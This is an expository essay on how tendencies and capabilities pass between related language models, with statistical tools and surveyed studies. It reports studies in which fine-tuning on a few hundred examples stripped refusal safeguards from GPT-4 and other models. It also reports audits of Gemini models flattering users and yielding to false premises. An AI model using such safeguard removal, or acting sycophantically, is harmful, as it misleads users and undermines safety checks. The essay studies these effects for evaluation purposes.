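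Δ = η JᵀJδ,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply this change by δ:

δ · Δ = η δᵀJᵀJδ = η ‖Jδ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's weights move towards the teacher's or, at worst, don't move in that direction. This is true whatever the input is about, so numbers can work as well as essays on owls, provided that the trait has slightly changed how the teacher writes them. As the student's weights approach the teacher's, its other behaviour is likely to become more like the teacher's too.

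The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. Its matrix J then differs from the teacher's, and copying the teacher's numbers moves its weights in a direction with no particular connection to δ. The derivation also covers only small steps. It gives the direction of the change but doesn't establish whether the trait will be strong enough to notice.

This matters in practice because developers often train new models on text from existing ones. Suppose Heron's developer uses Heron 4 to write training material for Heron 5 and removes every conversation in which Heron 4 gives way to an objection. Heron 5 might still become more likely to give way, because both models come from the same base. Another company that trained a model with a different base on the same filtered text would have less reason to worry. If the text were unfiltered, both companies' models would copy the behavior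 from the examples, and a shared base would matter much less.

Under Premise 3, a tendency can therefore spread in two ways after pretraining. Visible habits can pass between any two models when one learns from text the other wrote. Subliminal learning is less obvious and happens mostly between models of the same lineage, which is one reason to ask whether models share base weights as well as a brand name.

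### From a variant back to its base

Testers also draw conclusions about a base model from its variants. A company may publish an assistant but keep its base model private, or a safety team may fine-tune a model to find out what malicious users could get it to do. In both cases, the variant's behavior is the testers' only evidence about the base model.

This inference is weak for tendencies. Post-training is meant to change how a model tends to respond, and the 17.5-point gap in safety between the two Llama models shows how large that change can be. Someone who tested only Meta's assistant would greatly overestimate how often the base model refuses harmful requests.

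Capabilities are a better case, because a small amount of training can't add much new knowledge. Fraser and colleagues cite Zhan and colleagues, who removed GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 examples, and Yang and colleagues, who needed only 100 for other models and found that the models kept their other abilities. The models must already have known most of what they then explained about crime or weapons, and the training removed their tendency to refuse to share it. These experiments directly show only what the released assistant knew. Most of that knowledge probably came from pretraining, though the developer could have added some of it afterwards.

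A skill that appears after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the base model nearly had it when the fine-tuning was light. Suppose a tester starts with a 50% probability that the base model nearly had the skill, and that light fine-tuning would produce the skill 90% of the time if it did and 10% of the time if it didn't. If the skill appears after light fine-tuning, the probability that the base model nearly had it rises to 90%. With heavy fine-tuning, the two rates might be 95% and 80%, and the same result would raise the probability only to about 54%.

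Suppose the Heron base model answers questions in Welsh badly, while a variant trained on 500 Welsh conversations answers them well. The easiest way to check whether the base model already had the skill is to prompt it with text to continue. The tester can put several Welsh questions and answers before the new question and sample many continuations. If 2% of them are correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The base model then had the skill in some form, provided that the questions can't be answered correctly by guessing.

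The tester can also ask the variant about Welsh words that appear nowhere in the 500 conversations. If it knows what they mean, it must have learned them before fine-tuning. A related experiment fine-tunes the base model on 500 English conversations, which show it how to answer a question but contain no Welsh. If its Welsh answers improve as much as they did with the Welsh conversations, those conversations had mostly taught it the format. Fraser and colleagues similarly use a model's own answers to separate the effects of training itself from those of new material.

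The tester can also vary the amount of training. If performance jumps after 50 conversations and then barely changes up to 50,000, the training probably revealed a skill the base model already had. A slow climb over the whole range suggests that the training taught the skill. A control, such as a base model whose pretraining text contained no Welsh, makes the result easier to interpret. If the control learns just as fast from the same conversations, the skill is easy to teach, and its appearance in Heron is weak evidence that the Heron base already had it.

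These checks can disagree, partly because "nearly had it" is a matter of degree. A base model might know Welsh vocabulary but not the grammar, so that fine-tuning reveals the vocabulary and teaches the grammar. For someone worried about misuse, the distinction between revealing and teaching may not matter much. If 500 conversations and a few hours of computing are enough to produce a dangerous skill, anyone with the base weights can produce it, whether or not the base model "had" it beforehand. It is therefore useful to report how much training the skill took.

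A variant's failure at a task is much weaker evidence about its base model than a success. For example, if one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' multiple-choice models answers "B" when asked to explain a chemical reaction, that answer doesn't show how much chemistry its base model learned. Refusals are similarly uninformative, because they look the same whether or not the model has the knowledge to answer.

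Lower scores are harder to interpret. All seven fine-tuned Llama variants in Han and Takahashi's audit scored 1.9 to 12.5 points lower than Meta's assistant on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Some may have lost knowledge that the assistant had, while others may still have it but express it badly in the test's format. A tester could check by briefly training a variant on a few correctly formatted answers and seeing whether its score on other questions recovers.

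If a tester runs a variant 100 times without seeing some capability B, the result puts an upper limit on how often that variant shows B under those settings, but it doesn't establish what the base model or a sibling can do. To support a claim that no Heron model could do B, the tester would have to look for B in the members most likely to show it. These would include the base model with suitable prompts, and a variant trained both to stop refusing and to do B as well as possible. If a serious effort of that kind failed, that would be real evidence about the lineage, and stronger evidence if the same effort had drawn out other skills that the testers knew were there.

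## How much members of one family differ in behaviour

A school that has a result for Heron 4 and is about to switch to Heron 5 wants to know roughly what score to expect, not whether any Heron model could ever do B. The expected score depends on how much of Heron 4's behaviour comes from what all Heron models have in common. A simple statistical model turns an estimate of that share into a prediction.

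### Splitting a score into family and member

Suppose a tester measures how often each of many assistants gives way to an objection. Each model's score is the sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + family effect + member effect + error,

or y = μ + F + M + e. The overall mean μ is the average across all models in the comparison group. F is the distance between the family's average and μ, M is the distance between this member's true rate and its family's average, and e is the error from running only a limited number of conversations. If assistants give way in 40% of conversations on average and Heron 4 does so in 70%, the extra 30 points might consist of 20 that all Heron models share and 10 peculiar to Heron 4. They might equally consist of 5 and 25.

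A tester who has measured several members of several families can estimate the typical split. Write σ²(F) for the variance of the family effects and σ²(M) for the variance of the member effects. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance between models that lies between families:

r = σ²(F) / (σ²(F) + σ²(M)).

If r is 0, knowing a model's family doesn't help predict its score, and if r is 1, all members of a family have the same true score. The ratio also equals the expected correlation between two members of one family, because they share F but each has its own M. "Family" can have any of its five senses here, but r will usually depend on which one the tester uses, so the tester has to choose one before estimating r.

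### Predicting an untested sibling

Suppose the true rates of all assistants have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Heron 4's rate of 70% is then two standard deviations above the mean. If the rates follow a normal distribution and the tester has measured Heron 4 without error, an untested sibling's expected rate is 2r standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between siblings' rates. The standard deviation around that prediction is 15√(1 − r²) percentage points.

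| r | Prediction for Heron 5, in standard deviations above the mean | As a rate | Chance that Heron 5 gives way more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 1 | 40% ± 15 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 ± 0.95 | 49% ± 14 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 ± 0.6 | 64% ± 9 | 94% |

The prediction is less extreme than Heron 4's score because some of that score is probably Heron 4's own member effect, which Heron 5 doesn't share. With r = 0.8, the best guess is that 24 of the 30 extra points come from the family effect. The tester doesn't know exactly how large the family effect is, which adds r(1 − r) to the prediction's variance, and knows nothing about Heron 5's member effect, which adds 1 − r, for a total of 1 − r².

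When r = 0.3, the test of Heron 4 raises the estimate for Heron 5 by 9 points, but the spread is only 5% smaller than it would be if nobody had tested a Heron model.

Real scores rarely meet the two assumptions exactly. Rates near 0% or 100% can't follow a normal distribution, because they have no room to vary on one side. Measurement error also means that Heron 4's score predicts Heron 5's less well. If the tester ran only about 40 conversations, the standard error would be roughly 7.5 points, half the standard deviation between models. The expected score for Heron 5 at r = 0.8 would then fall from 64% to 59%, and the spread would grow from 9 points to about 10.5. With 1,000 conversations, these changes nearly disappear.

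The calculation also treats Heron 5 as a typical member of the family. If its developer trained it specifically to stand firm, that training could matter more than anything the tester knows about Heron 4.

### Evidence of family resemblance

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. The models came from six families, each a developer's series: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, then measured the average distance between two models' answers to the same prompt.

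For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest other model belonged to the same family. If family made no difference, we would expect about five, given the sizes of the six families. The closest pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released more than two years apart. With three other embedding programs, the count was between 19 and 22.

The result was weaker when the team compared models in two other ways, though both still gave well over five matches. A measure that compressed the pattern of disagreement across prompts into one number gave 17 matches. A measure that ignored which answer belonged to which prompt, and compared only how each model's answers were arranged relative to one another, gave 14.

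On this map, GPT-2, from 2019, and Qwen 2.5 72B were far from every other model, even those in their own families. Qiao and colleagues also found that later models tended to be closer to other companies' models, and several of the matches between companies involved recent GPT, Gemini and Qwen models. Knowing a model's family may therefore have been more useful for predicting the behaviour of models from 2024 than it is for models from 2026.

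Embedding distance reflects both the content and the style of a model's answers. Two siblings could be close because they use the same headings and write answers of similar length, even if one gives way to objections far more often than the other. The map shows that models in a family resemble each other in some way, but it doesn't give a value of r for sycophancy or any other particular tendency.

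Families also differ when models have almost nothing to respond to. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts from 16 open models in four families. They prompted the models with 36 openings that had no topic, such as "Actually," and left out the chat template, the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's.

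GPT-OSS, OpenAI's series of open models, wrote about programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of their texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen's models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Kwon and Zou also had another model grade the difficulty of the programming texts. It rated 68.2% of those from GPT-OSS as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of Llama's.

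Members of a family may behave alike because they learned from similar text. Kwon and Zou suggest this explanation for Qwen's exam questions, although they couldn't check its training data. Their figures pool all the members of a family, so a strong habit in one model could account for much of the family's percentage.

It isn't clear how much these habits matter in ordinary use. When the same openings were given in a chat template, the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss. Topic preferences didn't reliably indicate ability, since GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law but didn't necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks. A shared habit in unprompted text may therefore have little effect on how two models from the same family answer a pupil's question.

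### Telling siblings apart

If members of a family wrote identically, nobody could tell which one wrote a given text. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested this with 799 open-ended prompts. They trained a simple classifier on features of the responses, such as layout, grammar, word choice and meaning, then tested whether it could identify which model wrote each response to new prompts.

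Given one response and eight candidate models from different families, the classifier chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It could also tell two Llama models apart, though less reliably. Its accuracy ranged from 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which differ in size but belong to the same generation, to 72% for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, a model from a later generation. For Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of the same size, it was 66%. Guessing between two models would be right 50% of the time.

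Some close relatives were much easier to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues compared three "student" models with their larger "teachers". Each student had been distilled from its teacher, meaning that it learned partly by imitating the teacher. The classifier was right 75% of the time for the Llama pair, 78% for the Gemma pair and over 99% for the Mistral pair. A student can evidently develop a distinctive style even when it is trained partly by imitation.

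A classifier's success shows that two models differ, but not that they differ much. If a classifier identifies the right Llama model from a single response 61% of the time, a majority vote over 101 independent responses would be right about 99% of the time. Small, consistent differences in wording are enough to produce this result, so the two models could still back down equally often when challenged.

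Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences in judgement that surface habits couldn't explain. They asked ten open models to rate words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or morally good the thing was. With more than 100,000 words in total and five repetitions of each question, they collected 74.9 million ratings. They split each rating into five parts:

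rating = overall mean + word effect + model effect + model-by-word effect + noise.

The word effect captures agreement between models, for instance that they all rate "holiday" as more pleasant than "funeral". The model effect captures a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The model-by-word effect captures consistent differences that the other two effects don't explain, such as one model repeatedly rating a particular word unusually high.

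On average, 16.9% of the variance was specific to the combination of model and word. The share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seemed masculine or feminine. A model's peculiarities on one scale helped predict its peculiarities on the others, and did so better than another model's, so the differences weren't just random variation between repetitions.

This is evidence of differences between models in general, because Kriegmair and Wulff's analysis does not estimate a separate effect for model family. Only two pairs in the sample came from the same series: Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 235B, and GPT-OSS 20B with GPT-OSS 120B. Some of the 16.9% may reflect peculiarities shared by models in the same family.

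The result does show that summarising each model with one score can hide differences between models. For example, Heron 4 and Heron 5 could both give way in 60% of conversations, but Heron 4 mostly on history questions and Heron 5 mostly on science questions. Their member effects for the overall rate would be identical, but a science teacher would notice the difference. To detect it, the tester needs to test both models on the same questions and add an effect for each combination of model and question, as Kriegmair and Wulff did for words.

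### Larger and smaller members

Developers often sell a model family in several sizes. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, found little evidence that size explains the differences between models in the same family. Each of 16 models from ten families, acting as a clinical supervisor, wrote interpretations of 15 invented psychotherapy cases, for a total of 7,082 usable texts. The researchers registered their hypothesis and analysis plan before generating any of the texts.

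Each text's dissent score was one minus its average similarity to the other models' texts in the same run, so a high score means that the model's interpretation was unlike the others. Model identity accounted for 47.2% of the variance in dissent scores and the case for 19.9%.

The panel contained four pairs of models, each pair from the same series but different in size. The smaller model dissented more in the Claude and Mistral pairs, while the larger one did in the Gemma and DeepSeek pairs. Each difference was statistically clear, so size seemed to matter within each pair, but its effect in one series wouldn't have helped predict its effect in another.

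The 47.2% is based on shares of a small total. The models' average dissent scores ranged only from 0.082 to 0.118. Vega-Barbas and colleagues also calculated an effective number of voices, which would be 1 if all 16 texts were identical and 16 if they had nothing in common. The average was 1.69. When they drew 16 texts on the same case from a single model, the average was 1.43, so using 16 different models added only about a quarter of a voice. This slightly underestimates the panel's contribution, because the single-model texts came from prompts that listed the therapeutic approaches in different orders, which made them a little more varied.

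The share of variance due to model identity also depended on data cleaning. After seeing the results, the team removed 78 broken outputs, about 1% of the texts, using rules that ignored which model wrote them. Some of these outputs endlessly repeated one character. The published variances imply that model identity accounted for only about 12% of the variance before the removal, a quarter of its later share. The removal seems justified, since a string of repeated characters isn't an interpretation of a case. But so few texts had added enough noise to change the share this much that variance shares from different studies are hard to compare.

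The same study contains some evidence that models in a family resemble each other. Five series in the panel had two members each, and the average gap in dissent was 0.0069 within those series, compared with 0.0146 between series. If both figures are average gaps between two models and the scores are roughly normal, the first should be √(1 − r) times the second, where r is the correlation between members of the same series. That makes r about 0.78, but with only five pairs, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.97. Similar dissent scores also don't guarantee similar interpretations, because two models can be equally far from the consensus in different directions.

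Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found larger differences between models of different sizes. They described an imaginary traveller and asked nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families how likely that person was to choose each of 300 American airports as a destination. They compared the answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as their overlap decreases.

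The divergence between Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, averaged over 20 travellers, was 0.36 to 0.50. The 70B and 405B models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of travellers, and the 8B and 70B models for 5%. The number of airports over which a model spread its probabilities didn't rise or fall steadily with size. It was about 72 per answer for the 8B model, 29 for the 70B model and 45 for the 405B model, so it would have been wrong to infer from the smallest and largest models that the middle one lay between them.

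Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. This is clear when one of the models compared is the 8B Llama. It is less clear for the 70B and 405B Llama models, which differed by 0.36, while changing the traveller's age shifted the distribution by 0.33 on average, and the intervals overlap. The Qwen and Mistral sizes differed by only 0.14 to 0.28, but those figures came from a single test condition. The Llama gaps also shrink, to between 0.17 and 0.33, when measured in one condition, so Llama isn't obviously more varied than the other two families.

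### Sycophancy in three generations of Gemini

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of sycophancy within one brand. It tested eight of Google's Gemini models, from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, with 350 prompts designed to invite agreement or praise. Some prompts contained false premises, some proposed unethical acts, and in others the user demanded admiration for their intelligence. Each model answered under three conditions: with no added instruction, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer procedure for checking claims before answering. A Gemini 3.0 model scored the 8,830 responses for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful premise).

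Without an added instruction, the average score rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in generation 3.0. Higher scores are worse, so a tester who assumed that each generation would be at least as good as the last would have been wrong about 2.5, and one who examined only 2.5 would have expected 3.0 to do worse than it did.

Whether the Pro or Flash models were more sycophantic also changed between generations. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, at 1.94 against 1.71 averaged over all three conditions. In generation 3.0, Flash was more sycophantic, at 1.53 against an average of 1.46 for the Pro models. Better reasoning did not come with lower sycophancy across generations either. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 91.9% on a difficult science test and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62.1%, but their sycophancy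 scores were almost the same, at 1.42 and 1.43.

Requests for praise produced the highest scores:

| Generation | Scores on requests for praise, no added instruction | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Flash-Lite 2.41, Flash 2.77 | 2.59 |
| 2.5 | Flash 3.66, Flash-Lite 3.88, Pro 4.15 | 3.90 |
| 3.0 | Flash 2.64, Pro Preview 3.19, Pro Low 3.29 | 3.04 |

If we treat each generation as a family, these eight scores give an intraclass correlation of about 0.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score would have predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro's fairly well but Gemini 3.0 Flash's poorly, even though the two Flash models have more similar names. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three generations, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1. If we treat all Gemini models as one family, we can't calculate this correlation, because Keough tested no other brand.

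The short instruction reduced the average across all eight models from 2.21 to 1.16, a fall of 1.05 points, which is larger than the 0.74-point rise from generation 2.0 to 2.5. On requests for praise, it reduced the average from 3.27 to 1.28. Keough calls it a one-sentence prompt, but the published version has five sentences. The longer checking procedure reduced the average only to 1.42, and seven of the eight models did better with the short instruction.

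A score of 1.16 is close to the lowest possible, so the models can't have differed much under the short instruction. A company that always includes such an instruction may therefore see little difference between generations that behave quite differently without it.

The check against human judgement is weak. Five people, including Keough and three members of his family, rated 73 of the responses. They knew what the study was about but not which model had written each response. The judge model agreed with the panel on whether a response was sycophantic in 70 of the 73 cases, but the panel considered only nine responses sycophantic, and the judge missed three of those. On the five-point scale, the correlation between judge and panel was 0.23. Keough had deliberately picked responses that the judge found hard to score, which probably lowered the correlation. Even so, the panel provides little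 support for the exact scores.

The Gemini judge was also one of the eight models under test and received the lowest sycophancy score, so it may have favoured itself. A check with DeepSeek V3, a model from another company, suggests that such bias doesn't explain the rise and fall between generations. In the batch of responses that covered all three generations, the Gemini judge's scores were higher than DeepSeek's by 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51 points. Because the difference stayed at about half a point, it can't have created the peak in the middle generation.

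Keough acknowledges that the published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow, because the models all answered the same 350 prompts. Even with wider intervals, the rise from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 would be well above zero. The audit is therefore good evidence that Gemini's sycophancy rose and then fell, but weaker evidence of how severe it was at any point.

### Why resemblance and difference can both be large

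The studies measured different behaviours, so their findings don't conflict. Models trained on similar text may share favourite topics, while a tendency to flatter can change with one round of post-training. Even within Keough's audit, how much the generations differed depended on the kind of prompt. Generation 2.5 was far worse than generation 2.0 on requests for praise, but on prompts with false assumptions about the world, the judge recorded a refusal or correction in 97% to 98% of responses from every generation. A tester who used only the false-assumption prompts would have concluded that all three generations behaved alike.

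The type of task has a similar effect on style. When Modarres and colleagues' classifier chose between eight families, it was right 95% of the time on arguments and advice but only 36% of the time on requests to rewrite a text. A rewriting task leaves a model little freedom, so its stylistic habits are less visible.

The value of r also depends on the comparison group. Suppose member effects have a standard deviation of 9 points in every family. In a broad group of old and new models, family effects might have a standard deviation of 12, which gives r = 144/225 = 0.64. Among this year's leading assistants, family effects might have a standard deviation of only 4.5, and r would fall to about 0.2, even though the Heron models would differ from each other as much as before. If different companies' models are becoming more alike, as Qiao and colleagues' map suggests, r will fall unless models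 within each family become more alike too.

A prediction can be more precise in percentage points even when r is lower. The prediction for Heron 5 has a spread of about 11.5 points in the broad group and about 10 in the narrow group, because knowing that a model is one of this year's leading assistants already rules out many possible scores. Someone choosing between families needs a high r before relying on the brand, but a school that only wants to know Heron 5's approximate rate should look at the spread in points.

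Vega-Barbas and colleagues found that whether a model looks like an outlier depends on the comparison group as well as on the model. In an earlier panel of three, GPT-4o was the most unusual member in 67% of runs. The models and cases were unchanged in the panel of 16, but GPT-4o was the most unusual member in only 20% of runs, because two of the new members were more unusual.

Measuring r precisely for a behaviour would take far more families than any of these studies included. If r were 0.5, a tester would need nearly 60 families with two tested members each to estimate it with a standard error of 0.1. With ten such families, the standard error would be 0.25, too large to distinguish strong resemblance from weak.

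For a single purchase, testing the new model is easier than predicting its behaviour from an earlier one. Even if r were known to be 0.8 and the tester had measured Heron 4 perfectly, the prediction for Heron 5 would have a spread of 9 points. About 30 conversations with Heron 5 would give its rate with a standard error of the same size, and 100 would reduce that to about 5 points.

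## Counting related models: shared ancestry and effective sample size

A school that wants to buy Heron 5 only needs to test Heron 5, but a journalist who writes that chatbots in general give way under pressure has to argue from a sample of chatbots. Counting the models tested can exaggerate the evidence for such a general claim, because the results from related models partly duplicate one another.

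### Fixed and random effects

Psycholinguists had a similar problem. They often tested many people on a few dozen words, then drew conclusions about the whole language. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. A researcher picks some of each at random, and her nouns happen to be easier. With enough participants, she will find a statistically significant advantage for nouns, and new participants given the same words will confirm it. A colleague who happened to pick easier verbs would find the opposite just as reliably, though each result is true only of the words tested.

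These researchers treated words as a *fixed effect*, meaning their analysis took the chosen words as given. A researcher who treats words as a *random effect* regards them as a sample from a larger set and counts chance variation in which words were chosen as a source of error.

Ball and colleagues found the same problem in tests of GPT-4. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in 500 random lists of 20 fruits, and it was right 48.2% of the time. The usual margin of error, about 4 points, covers the variation from drawing different lists but not from changing the words in them or rewording the question. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when they reworded the question and fell to 29.6% when the lists contained "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of "mango" and "peach".

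Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends treating models as fixed effects and questions as random effects. He compared six open models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions, and their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Because all six answered the same questions, the difficulty of each question cancels out when two models are compared. This reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.3.

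That is the right analysis for choosing among those six models, but it doesn't support a claim about a seventh. If *n* unrelated models each answer *q* questions of their own, the variance of their average score as an estimate for the whole group is

σ²/n + σ²(e)/(nq),

where σ² is the variance between models and σ²(e) is the variance from one question to the next. More questions reduce only the second term. After allowing for chance in the choice of questions, the six models' accuracies have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Even with unlimited questions, their average would have a standard error of about 0.7 points as an estimate for all such models. That also assumes a random sample of unrelated models, whereas Mandujano Reyes chose these six because their scores were close, and three of them are Mistral models.

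Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, treat models as a sample. They had seven models, each from a different company, score 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with financial analysts on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between transcripts that were consistent across models. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall, and 32.2% came from differences between models that varied from transcript to transcript.

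We can use these shares to calculate how much averaging helps. If we only want to rank the transcripts, a model's general tendency to score high doesn't matter, and the reliability is 0.52 for one model and 0.344 / (0.344 + 0.322/7), or 0.88, for an average over seven. If the level of the score also matters, this tendency counts as error, and the reliability is 0.34 for one model and 0.79 for the seven-model average. The shares varied widely between measures. The seven-model average reached a reliability of 0.80 for ranking on ten of the 13 measures, but for levels on only five.

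Boustanifar and Mansouri call the 33.4% a provider effect, but they tested only one model per provider. Their data can't separate what all of OpenAI's models share from what is specific to the one they tested.

### The effective number of models

Suppose a tester does have several members of each family. There are *n* models in equal families of *m*, so there are n/m families. The average contains n/m independent family effects and *n* independent member effects, which gives it a variance of

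σ²(F) × m/n + σ²(M)/n.

If r is the intraclass correlation, then σ²(F) = rσ² and σ²(M) = (1 − r)σ², and the variance becomes

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The average of *n* unrelated models would have a variance of σ²/n. The related models are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of unrelated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect and usually credit it to Leslie Kish, who wrote about survey sampling in 1965. Pollsters need it because neighbours tend to resemble each other, so interviewing 20 people on one street gives less information than interviewing 20 across a city.

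For 20 models in four families of five, the effective number is 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 4.8, when r is 0.8. When r is 0.3, it is 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 9.1.

| Models tested | Effective number, r = 0.3 | Effective number, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unrelated models | 20 | 20 |
| 20 models, ten families of two | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| 20 models, four families of five | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 models, four families of 25 | 12.2 | 5.0 |
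| 20 models, one family | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The effective number cannot exceed the number of families divided by r. At r = 0.8, testing 80 more models from the same four families adds almost nothing to it. If true rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 15 points, a tester who treated the original 20 as unrelated would report a margin of about 7 points either side of the average, when the correct margin is about 13.

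Under a simple average, unequal family sizes lower the effective number, and *m* in the formula becomes the sum of the squared family sizes divided by *n*. If 17 of the 20 models belong to one family and the other three are unrelated, the effective number at r = 0.8 is only 1.7. Averaging within each family first, then across the four families, raises it to 4.2.

Running the same model again doesn't add another model to the sample. On one of the datasets in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

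### When relatedness helps

Shared ancestry makes it harder to estimate a general rate, but it can make a comparison more precise. For example, a tester can check whether post-training makes models more likely to give way by comparing each base model with its own instruct version. This removes the family effect, which appears in both scores. If each score has variance σ² and the two scores have correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r), compared with 2σ² for two unrelated models.

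With a standard deviation of 15 points and r = 0.8, the average difference between four base models and four unrelated instruct models would have a standard error of 10.6 points. With four matched pairs, the standard error would be 4.7 points. A tester would need 20 unrelated models on each side to get the same precision.

Four pairs are still only four observations of what post-training does. Two of the families in Mandujano Reyes's comparison include a base model and a version trained for conversation. Mistral's first instruct version scored 5.3 points below its base model, while Yi's chat version scored 1.8 points above its base model. The Yi difference could be chance, but the Mistral difference is about four standard errors. A tester who had only the Mistral pair might have concluded that instruction training lowers accuracy, and testing on more questions would have made that conclusion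 look more certain.

### Shared errors across developers

The effective-number formula assumes that different families are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% if models chose at random among the wrong options. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with about 33% for random choice.

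Kim and colleagues then estimated what made two models agree more. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and architecture was often unknown. Accuracy mattered more there. They estimated that two Helm models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 13 points more of their shared errors than two average models do. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, the effect of sharing a developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

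The random baseline makes the agreement in these figures look more striking than it is. Question writers try to make wrong options tempting, so two models with nothing in common would often choose the same one. Mistakes in the answer key also create agreement, because two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The differences between pairs are more informative than the averages, because every pair answered the same questions. They show that models agree more when they share a developer or architecture, but that much of the agreement remains when they share neither.

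Related models don't always have similar names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A tester who counted them separately because they came from different developers would probably have counted nearly the same model twice.

Later studies also found more agreement across families than the formula assumes. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images. Pairs of models had results that correlated across questions at 0.67 on average within families and 0.53 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases,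 and models from the same family weren't measurably more alike than models from different families.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. That is not far from the 1.69 effective voices in Vega-Barbas and colleagues' panel. Only two of the 36 pairs of models came from the same family, so family resemblance can't explain most of the correlation. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it differed from the majority of 100 people, who often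 disagreed among themselves.

Using Kohli's 0.391 as r would be a mistake when estimating a general rate. The number of effective votes depends on whether models fail on the same questions, while the effective number of models depends on how far their overall rates differ between and within families. Suppose ten models all get the same 40% of the questions wrong. Their errors correlate perfectly, so a vote among the ten is no better than one model's answer. Their error rates are also identical, so a tester who wanted the average rate would need only one of them.

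Shared errors limit claims about "models in general." Today's developers train on much of the same text, so a habit that comes from this text may appear in every family a tester samples. The sample then supports a claim about models trained on similar text, but a model trained on very different text could behave differently.

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists came across the problem of related cases in 1889, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies may share a custom because they have a common history or borrowed it from each other. Twenty societies with the same custom might therefore reflect only one invention. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

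Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, illustrates how much shared ancestry can distort a result. Languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, the correlation is 0.39, and an analysis that treats the languages as independent gives a range of 0.34 to 0.44. Jäger then split both variables into a part shared within each language family and a part specific to each language. The correlation was 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them. If having more speakers made a language gain sounds, we would expect a positive correlation within families too.

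As with Ana and the other typists, a correlation across language models could disappear or reverse within each family.

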